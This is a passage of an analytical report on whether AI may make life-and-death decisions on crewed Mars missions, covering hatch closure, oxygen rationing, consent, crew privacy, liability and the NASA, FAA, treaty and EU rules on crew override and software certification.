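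There is far less time to decide when to close a hatch than to respond to the oxygen shortage. Suppose one astronaut is inside a leaking module. Keeping the hatch open for another 20 seconds gives that person a 60 per cent chance of escaping, but adds a 10 per cent risk that the other three die. On average, waiting saves 0.6 lives and loses 0.3. If the added risk were above 20 per cent, closing the hatch at once would save more lives on average.

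When a module is leaking, software can use the pressure to estimate the risk of closing the hatch on someone inside and the risk of waiting for them. But designers must decide whether a death the software causes by closing the hatch counts the same as a death it allows by waiting. They have to decide before launch who bears the risk, as with software that can destroy a crewed rocket. The best rule is probably a fixed pressure limit that the whole crew has practised with, so that the hatch closes at the same point whether the pilot or the scientist is inside.

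In a rescue, the person at risk can often choose. Suppose an astronaut lies unconscious outside the ship, and a rescue attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of killing the rescuer. The attempt would save 0.3 lives on average, but that does not entitle a machine to order someone outside. The Institute of Medicine notes that society expects rescue only in limited circumstances, such as when it is consistent with professional duties or when the benefit far outweighs the risk. A crew should agree before launch how far the duty to rescue goes. In an emergency, the AI could give the odds and the astronauts could decide who goes.

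Ending treatment is harder because the patient may be unable to speak and the rest of the crew may benefit from the death. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight*, a guideline from German and European aerospace medicine societies, warns that saving the mission could conflict with the patient's interests, but on this point it offers questions for reflection rather than recommendations. An AI might estimate that a patient has a 2 per cent chance of recovery, but the estimate does not show whether that chance justifies using the ship's oxygen and drugs.

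The guideline also says that consulting the family would be virtually impossible. That is true of resuscitation, which usually succeeds or fails within minutes. A decision to end weeks of intensive care leaves time for relatives to reply, except during a communications blackout. Astronauts should write down their wishes before launch and be free to change them during the flight. A doctor on Earth should give a second opinion, because everyone aboard has a stake in the decision.

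There is usually also time to discuss whether to abandon part of the mission for a sick crew member. An AI can estimate how much a landing would raise the patient's risk of death, but the patient, the rest of the crew and the agency should decide how much risk the science is worth.

### The 2014 ethics framework

The Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, wrote its six principles for missions that might not meet NASA's health standards, such as its radiation limits. It did not have AI in mind, so the last column of the table applies the principles to a new question.

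| Principle | What it asks of NASA | What it implies for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Take every feasible measure to reduce risk | Use the machine where tests show it is safer, and increase its authority gradually |
| Beneficence | Consider the benefits to science, society and later crews | State whether the mission's goals may ever count against a life |
| Favourable balance | Weigh risks and benefits systematically, and state the values used | Publish the weights in the rule |
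| Respect for autonomy | Inform astronauts and let them choose | Show them the rule and its error rates before they accept it |
| Fairness | Share risks and benefits through a fair process | Check that forecasts do not favour one group |
| Fidelity | Provide lifetime health care in return for the risk | Care for those the rule injures, as well as for those it saves |

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework*, a chapter of the same 2014 report, applies these principles to decisions at three levels. NASA would first decide whether missions outside its health standards are ever acceptable, then whether a particular mission qualifies, and finally who should fly. The chapter rejects looser standards, even for long missions alone, but would allow exceptions for individual missions, using criteria set beforehand and independent advice.

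Delegation could follow the same order. The agency would first decide whether a machine may ever apply a rule that puts one astronaut at risk, then approve the rule and software for a particular ship, and then ask each astronaut to agree. Independent advice would be very important, because delegation might save the agency money by letting it fly fewer specialists.

The framework is less useful once the oxygen is running out, because it mainly concerns risks that people accept before launch, and its principle of fairness could support either a lottery among all four crew members or one that excuses the pilot. *Medical ethics of long-duration spaceflight* also notes that the framework focuses on missions outside health standards, and calls for a common framework for governments and companies. That common framework should cover choices between crew members, because a crew from several countries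 might otherwise apply different rules.

### Should a machine make the choice?

Defenders of human authority object that a machine cannot be held accountable. The Space Review's *More than machines* raises the same problem with autonomous exploration and argues that people should keep making the value judgements. However, the people who approve a fixed rule can answer for it, perhaps better than a commander who had to choose in a panic. This reply fails if a learned model ranks the crew in a way nobody can explain.

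A commander who shares the crew's fate has a strong reason to survive at someone else's expense, which troubled the court in Dudley's case. A machine does not share that fate, but neither do controllers on Earth, and astronauts accept their instructions.

Another objection is that the calculation offends human dignity. Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder* retells a case of Lin's in which a driverless car sends its owner over a cliff to avoid hitting a car with two people in it. The software counts the owner only as one life against two. Four astronauts can discuss their rule beforehand, and a lottery treats them as equals whether a person or a computer runs it, but scoring each person's usefulness does not. If the software updated those scores throughout the voyage, the crew would spend three years being ranked by how expendable they were.

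Supporters of delegation can argue that an AI would be impartial. Dudley killed the youngest and weakest person in the boat, whereas an AI has no friends aboard and no life of its own to save. But its forecasts may be biased. If most of its medical data came from men, it might underestimate a woman's chance of recovery and rank her lower. The Institute of Medicine warns that leaving women out of early missions would prolong such gaps in the data. A lottery avoids this problem because it doesn't require a forecast for each person.

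The need for speed is a strong reason to delegate decisions about hatches to AI, but a weak one for decisions about oxygen or drugs, where there is usually time to consult Earth. Even at the hatch, the software only has to apply a limit quickly and does not need to compare the people on either side.

Delegation might also spare a commander from choosing a friend to die and then leading the survivors for months, but drawing lots would do that just as well. In the oxygen case, someone would still have to carry out the decision, unless the machine could cut off one person's air.

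The case for letting a machine close a hatch at a fixed limit is therefore fairly strong, but the case for letting one choose which crew member to put at risk is very weak. Even a machine that only gives advice could effectively make that choice, because people readily follow a computer's recommendations. In an oxygen shortage, the AI should report the supply, the deadline and every way to save all four crew members. It should forecast the effect of losing a particular person only if the crew's agreed rule requires it.

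### Agreeing before launch

The National Academies' chapter says consent is valid only if the person is competent, chooses freely and understands the consequences. Astronauts are clearly competent. Whether they choose freely is less certain, because places on a flight are rare. The chapter cites a 2008 NASA rule under which an astronaut who refused to take part in research could lose their place on the mission. An astronaut who objected to the rule an AI would follow might also fear losing their place.

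It is difficult for crew members to understand what they are consenting to because so much about the voyage is unknown. Bousdoukou (2024) suggests that informed consent may have reached its limit, and asks whether agreeing to go is more like signing a waiver for a bungee jump or joining the first human trial of a treatment. A fixed rule for rationing oxygen is easier to understand than the long-term effects of radiation. The crew could simulate an oxygen shortage and see whom the rule would sacrifice. Simulation would work less well for a learned model, which might decide differently in the next emergency.

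People may also prefer different rules once they know their roles. In the oxygen example, an astronaut who did not yet know their role would have a 68 per cent chance of surviving under the rule that saves the most lives, 64 per cent in a lottery that excuses the pilot and 57 per cent in a lottery among all four. That astronaut might choose the first rule, but a scientist who knew it meant certain death would not. The lottery that excuses the pilot is easier to agree on because everyone is more likely to survive than in a lottery among all four.

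Consent has limits even when it is free and informed. The Institute of Medicine notes that a victim's consent does not always excuse the person who injures them. Freitas, citing Robinson, asks whether a person killed in space had agreed to that possibility in a contract before the mission. Such a contract could show that the selection was fair, but it might not justify killing someone who resists.

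Because nobody can leave a ship on its way to Mars, the Institute treats an astronaut's consent to the mission as irrevocable from launch, whereas volunteers in medical research may withdraw at any time. But astronauts could still withdraw their consent to an AI making decisions for them, because the crew can end the AI's authority without turning the ship round. They should also keep the right to refuse medical treatment.

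A lottery would not work if people could withdraw after seeing the result. One solution is to let any astronaut withdraw before an emergency, provided the others learn of it at once, and to allow no withdrawals once an emergency triggers the lottery. The judge in the Holmes case thought the others could use force against a loser who resisted. A machine should not have that power, even though all four astronauts could die if the loser refused, because software able to cut off an astronaut's air could do so by mistake.

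### Privacy from a system that judges fitness

To judge whether astronauts are fit to work, an AI may need to monitor them constantly. Bowers's *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars* describes systems that could detect stress from speech, sleep, heart rate and sweat. These systems might find a problem early, but astronauts could experience them as control instead of care. In early use, CIMON, a talking assistant for astronauts, sometimes misread emotions.

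Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks four astronauts for impairment every day for three years and wrongly flags a healthy person in 1 per cent of the 4,380 checks. That makes about 44 false alarms. If it also detects 90 per cent of five real episodes, only about one flag in 11 is correct. A flag should therefore lead to a private conversation or a short test, and never directly to a loss of command.

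Astronauts also have reasons to hide symptoms. Bowers points out that they may fear losing later flights. A rule that gives oxygen or drugs to the people most likely to survive adds another reason, because admitting to a weak heart could reduce an astronaut's chance of getting either. Hiding symptoms worsens both the forecasts and the astronauts' care, and a lottery removes the incentive that the survival rule adds.

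Removing names from the records offers little protection in such a small crew. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a mission with two men who both later develop prostate cancer. Anyone could tell whose records those were. The National Academies' chapter suggests a "trusted broker" to control researchers' access to the data. On the ship, the medical officer could see the full record while the commander learned only whether someone was fit for a task. A pilot could not expect to hide failing eyesight before a landing, but the commander would not need to know what the pilot told a counselling program.

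### Who answers for a death

Suppose the software closes a hatch and an astronaut inside dies. If the hatch closed at the agreed pressure limit, the agency is mainly responsible, since it approved the limit and sent the crew. The astronauts' consent makes the decision easier to defend but does not shift all responsibility to them. If a programming error closed the hatch too early, the developer should answer for the error, and the agency for not finding it in testing.

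A commander should answer for choices that were really theirs, such as turning off a safeguard or ignoring a clear warning. It would be unfair to blame a commander who had two seconds to stop the hatch. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The risk of this is high on a spacecraft, where an agency and its contractor could both find it convenient to blame the commander.

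Whatever the law requires of states, the agency should name the people who approve each rule before launch. The ship should keep a record of the sensor readings, the software's output and the crew's actions, and send copies to Earth when it can. Because the agency and the developer would both have an interest in the result, investigators independent of them should examine the record.

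## Which safety standards apply and what they leave out

Investigators examining a death would compare the ship's record with the rules it had to meet. For a NASA crew, these are mainly the agency's human-rating rules, which cover software in general but were not written for learned models. NASA has left open whether these rules are adequate for Mars. A private crew would have much less legal protection.

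### NASA's human-rating rules

The technical rules are in a standard called NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA (2023) copied them from an older directive without changing any requirement. They apply to craft that NASA builds or operates and to private craft that carry people on its missions. A "catastrophic" event is one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard, or destroys a major part of the ship in a way that could. Three of the requirements matter most for delegation:

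- The ship must be able to keep every function whose loss would be catastrophic running without help from Earth (4.3.9).
- The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe (4.4.2).
- The crew must be able to steer the ship by hand (4.5.1). The exception is the part of a launch from Earth within the atmosphere, roughly the first 30 kilometres, if the loads and heat on the rocket leave a pilot no useful choice.

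A crew that could run the air supply by hand would satisfy the requirement for independence from Earth.

NASA's steering requirement rules out designs that limit the crew to options offered by the automatic guidance. If the same requirement applied on Mars, a lander that flew itself and let the crew pick a landing site from a list would not meet it, although that may be the safest arrangement for people weakened by months of weightlessness.

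NASA's inspector general reported in March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Starship lunar lander meets this requirement. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the inspector general was concerned that NASA was not ensuring that Starship would comply. A binding rule can therefore still be in dispute late in a spacecraft's development.

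### The rules for deep space

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out HEOMD-003, a version of the human-rating requirements for missions beyond low Earth orbit. NASA's Orion capsule and its rocket remain under the older directive. HEOMD-003 repeats the requirements on override and manual steering, and sets a goal of making critical functions fully independent of outside control. For slow hazards, it relaxes the rule on independence from Earth if the crew has a craft that can take it home. That exception would rarely help a crew on its way to Mars, which might need a year to get back.

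Two requirements deal with astronauts who cannot act. The ship must be able to bring an incapacitated astronaut home. Once a launch from the Moon has begun, it must be able to finish without help from anyone aboard or on Earth, because the acceleration might disable the crew. The crew can still override the automated launch.

Bayt's list of unfinished work includes determining whether the technical requirements apply to Mars missions and are adequate for them. The abort rules cover Earth orbit, the journey to the Moon and the descent to its surface, but not a descent to Mars. NASA aims to be able to abort a lunar descent at any point. Applying that goal to Mars could mean adding a heavy escape system that might itself kill the crew.

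The requirements are binding, but NASA can waive them, only with the support of the head of its exploration programmes and the agreement of its safety chief, chief engineer, chief medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center. Programmes have more freedom with the supporting engineering and medical standards. Bayt has a category for standards that a programme must follow exactly as written, but lists none in it, so a programme may propose an equivalent to any of the supporting standards.

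### Redundancy and software

NASA requires a ship to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, and emergency equipment such as fire extinguishers does not count towards this. It exempts some hazards, including failure of the main structure, if engineers control them in other ways. It also warns that identical backups may be useless when unexpected conditions cause the failure.

Bayt applies this warning to computers that run the same software. A programme can respond in one of three ways:

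1. It can provide a different backup that controls the hazard, which may include different software. Bayt prefers this wherever possible.
2. It can plan to restart or repair the software, if there is enough time before the failure causes harm.
3. It can accept the risk, with a documented justification, when neither of these is practical.

Restarting an oxygen controller could count as its backup, because the air in a cabin lasts for hours. A landing computer usually would not have time to restart, so its designers would need a different backup or permission to accept the risk.

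NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* puts software for crewed spacecraft in Class A, the agency's strictest class, and identifies 14 human-rating requirements that concern software. For safety-critical parts, NASA's *Autonomous Operation* calls for tests that cover all the code, but such coverage reveals little about a neural network. NASA also concedes that proving complex software has no hazardous behaviour is very difficult, so the ship must be able to limit the harm if such behaviour occurs.

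### How much risk NASA accepts

NASA sets a limit on the probability of losing crew for each mission. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the limits for the first two Artemis landings as about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole flight. The difference, roughly 1 in 120, is the risk allowed for everything else, including launch and the return to Earth. NASA set a limit of 1 in 270 for its commercial flights to the ISS.

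The published rules contain no figure for Mars. Suppose NASA accepted the same 1 in 30 risk and allowed a tenth of it, 1 in 300, for wrong decisions by onboard software. With an average of 5.1 urgent incidents on the voyage, the software could make a fatal mistake in no more than about one in 1,500 incidents. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 4,600 independent simulated emergencies without a fatal mistake.

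Under the deep-space rules, a flight whose risk exceeds the agency's threshold can go ahead only if the NASA Administrator approves it. Both sets of rules also warn that a calculated probability is not enough to show that a system is safe. This matters especially for learned software, because nobody has a reliable estimate of its failure rate to use in the calculation.

### The override rule in three emergencies

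The exception to the override rule concerns the handover to manual control. It does not depend on whether the crew would make a better decision afterwards, so an agency cannot deny an override simply because its AI is usually right.

During a launch from Earth, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail. The crew and the ground must also be able to start one, because they may have information that the abort system lacks. The crew can switch off automatic aborts if there is time, as Apollo crews could with two of their abort triggers. But once a rocket starts to break up, there is no time for a safe handover, so the exception allows the abort system to act without a veto.

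Oxygen control is different because the crew has hours to act, so they must be able to take over from an AI that runs the oxygen valve. But if a badly designed ship had no manual valve, switching off the AI would also cut off the oxygen. The designers could then claim the exception for catastrophic handovers because of their own poor design. NASA's requirements for fault tolerance and crew control should prevent this, but the exception would be clearer if it applied only where no practical design could make the handover safe.

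It is less clear whether the override rule applies to drugs, because its examples are aborts and changes in the ship's configuration or mode, not medical treatment. But NASA counts the death of one crew member as catastrophic, and a drug pump controlled by AI could kill someone, so the crew should be able to override it. Stopping an antibiotic for ten minutes would do little harm, but a drug that supports blood pressure in septic shock can wear off within minutes. The pump should therefore keep giving the last approved dose while an astronaut takes over, and have a separate button that stops the drug at once. NASA would also have to decide whether "the crew" includes a patient who wants to refuse the drug.

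### Guidance written for AI

NASA and aviation regulators have published guidance that deals with AI directly, but most of it has little legal force. NASA's handbook for software engineers now includes a checklist, *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, with several items on AI. The table compares the checklist with other guidance from NASA, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

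| Guidance | What it adds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's ethical framework for AI (2021) | AI should be fair, explainable, accountable, safe, human-centred and robust | Advice |
| NASA's software certification checklist | Approval of AI before flight, correct confidence levels, transparency, warnings of hazards | Guidance for certification |
| ECSS machine-learning handbook (2024) | Methods for developing and checking learned models for space | Advice |
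| EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI (2025) | Ways to show that learned systems in aviation are trustworthy | None until adopted |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety (2024) | Separate treatment of fixed models and models that keep learning | A plan |

NASA's checklist is the most useful of these for a Mars ship because it calls for evidence about particular decisions. When an AI gives the medical officer a diagnosis with 95 per cent confidence, the diagnosis should be correct about 95 per cent of the time. Checking that figure to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 independent cases with known diagnoses. NASA would have to take nearly all of them from patients on Earth.

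EASA divides AI into systems that assist people, systems that work with people as a team, and advanced automation. Its guidance so far concentrates on the first two. Advanced automation includes machines whose actions nobody can override, for example after the pilots have lost control. Such machines are closest to what a Mars ship would need if its crew were unconscious. In its guidance, EASA also assumes that the model stops learning before approval. In the United States, the FAA still certifies aircraft software under general safety rules, and in its roadmap it proposes starting with low-risk uses of AI and extending them gradually.

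An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office has more force within NASA. It requires federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with a major effect on health or safety, and to provide human oversight. It appears to cover an AI medical assistant on a NASA mission, although it was not written for spacecraft and agencies can waive its requirements.

### Private crews under US law

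A company that sent its own crew to Mars would not need NASA's certification. The FAA would license the launch, mainly to protect the public. Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the agency from regulating the safety of the people aboard, and a 2024 law extended that bar to 1 January 2028. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed flight, or caused a dangerous close call. This exception would therefore do little to protect the first crew to rely on a new AI.

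Some basic rules already apply because a disabled crew could endanger people on the ground. A company must provide breathable air and a way to detect and put out fires. Before carrying passengers, it must test the vehicle's hardware and software together in flight. These rules do not set a maximum error rate for software or require a medical system for a long voyage.

Passengers give informed consent instead of relying on government certification. The company must describe the known risks to passengers in writing, warn them that there may be unknown ones and give them the vehicle's safety record. It must also tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask questions before they sign. The company must give paid crew members a similar warning about the lack of certification.

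This procedure suits a short flight better than a voyage to Mars. The FAA's authority covers launch and the return to Earth, not the months between them or a landing on another planet. The company probably would not have to explain how its AI might ration oxygen or how often it misdiagnoses appendicitis. A careful company could still disclose both, and passengers should insist that it does.

### What the space treaties settle

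Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies. The United States would therefore remain responsible for an American company's Mars flight even if an AI had been in command. But the treaty does not define adequate supervision, and a ship is difficult to supervise when it is 20 light-minutes away or out of contact for weeks.

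Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and its personnel, including on another planet. US criminal law explicitly covers American-registered spacecraft from when the doors close before launch until one opens on Earth after landing. An astronaut on such a craft who killed a crewmate to save oxygen could be tried in an American court, whatever the crew had agreed. These laws treat the AI as part of the craft, so prosecutors would have to look for fault among the people and companies that built, approved or used it.

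The treaties do little to compensate a crew for a bad decision by software. The 1972 Liability Convention excludes claims by citizens of a launching state against that state, and by foreigners taking part in the flight. An injured astronaut or a bereaved family would have to rely on national law, contracts or insurance. An international crew should agree before launch on how claims would be handled, including which country's courts would hear them.

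### European law aboard a ship

The European Union's AI Act can apply to software that a company sells or uses in the EU, but spacecraft are not on its list of products whose AI safety components count as high-risk. The controller for a ship's air supply would therefore probably not have to meet the Act's strictest requirements, even though a mistake could kill everyone aboard.

Medical software is more likely to fall under the Act. An assistant sold in Europe as a medical device could count as high-risk if it needs an independent assessment. Its maker would then have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. It is unclear whether these duties would still apply aboard an American-registered spacecraft, and no court has had to decide.

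The European Commission proposed a separate EU Space Act in June 2025. It focuses on avoiding collisions and debris, protecting space systems from cyberattacks and limiting environmental harm. These rules could make a Mars ship's computers more secure, but they would not determine when an AI may treat an astronaut or overrule a commander.

### Gaps in the rules

NASA's software rules call for engineers to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. For a neural network, they would have to trace each requirement to training data and test results instead, and NASA would have to decide how much of this evidence is enough.

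AI agents fit the rules even less well. NASA requires a ship to tolerate at least one accidental wrong action by an operator, and it defines an operator as a human. An agent that sends the same wrong command would fall under the broader rule on hazardous software, which does not specify how many mistakes the ship must survive. The override rule concerns automation at the level of the whole system, so an agent might change hundreds of small settings, such as alarm limits, without making any single change large enough to trigger the rule.

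NASA reviews a ship's certification before each mission. If a change, such as an AI update during the flight, increases the risk to the crew, it can require a new certification from senior officials on Earth. Officials who had already studied the update could answer the crew within an hour or so, except during a communications blackout. The rules do not cover how to certify a new model while the crew depends on the old one, or what to do if both are unsafe.

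Medical AI could also fall outside NASA's rules for critical software if the agency treated it only as a source of advice. NASA's definition covers any software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event, which arguably includes an assistant that recommends a fatal dose. But an assistant classed as emergency equipment would not have to meet the full design and testing requirements for normal systems. That exemption should not apply to an assistant the crew consults every week.

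The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably regulate NASA's assistant if a company sold it to hospitals. US law exempts some software that only advises health professionals who can check its reasoning, but it doesn't exempt software that interprets medical images, as NASA's does. A Mars crew's medical officer also might not be a health professional. The exemption is therefore not a good reason to apply a lower standard in space.

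In its handbook, NASA goes beyond its standard and says that the ship should be able to put itself in a safe state if the whole crew is incapacitated. The handbook does not specify how the software should determine that nobody can act, what it may do beyond keeping people alive, or when it must return control. NASA's old rules for the Space Shuttle included only people in the order of succession for the commander.

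### Proposals and their costs

NASA could close several of these gaps in its next revision of the human-rating standard. It deferred many comments on the 2023 version to a later one, which it intends to align with its plans for the Moon and Mars. Making the checklist's AI items binding would be a sensible start, because NASA has already written them. They would still need numerical limits, such as a maximum gap between a displayed confidence level and the true success rate.

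NASA could adapt the FDA's approach to software updates. Since 2022, US law has allowed a medical-device maker to get advance approval for a plan that specifies what it may later change in its software and how it will test each change. A similar plan could let a Mars crew install a better ultrasound model without a new certification. It would not cover an unexpected fault that required a different kind of change, so senior officials would still have to be available.

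Private crews would need a change in law or strong industry standards. In 2023 the RAND Corporation recommended letting the ban on passenger-safety rules expire, while the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, argued for extending it. Companies worry that early rules would raise costs and lock in designs before anyone knows which are safest. That concern is reasonable for rules about detailed designs, but a duty to report serious software errors would restrict designs very little and would help later crews.

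*New Practice for Human Factors in Commercial Spaceflight*, from the standards body ASTM, proposes voluntary guidance on design, crew selection, training, maintenance, protection of the people aboard and risk assessment. It could help companies design controls that a tired crew can use. But because it is a general guide to human factors, it would not set an acceptable failure rate for an AI that runs the air supply.

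More protection also means more weight. Four people use about 3.2 kilograms of oxygen a day, so a 30-day reserve that works without the main controller would need nearly 100 kilograms of oxygen, plus tanks and valves. NASA warns that extra redundancy can make a ship less safe, because it adds mass and complexity and uses power. This is a good reason not to duplicate every AI function, but the crew cannot do without oxygen, so it is a weak reason to omit a simple oxygen backup.

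Delay may be the hardest objection to answer. Under Bayt's rules, a programme has to prepare 23 kinds of evidence over five stages of review. If NASA fixed the medical model three years before launch, it would be six years old by the time the crew came home, and much better models might exist on Earth. Age hardly matters for a valve controller, because the physics of the cabin will not change. NASA could certify the fixed limits and the testing procedure for medical advice early and choose the model closer to launch, but it would then have less time to find the model's mistakes.
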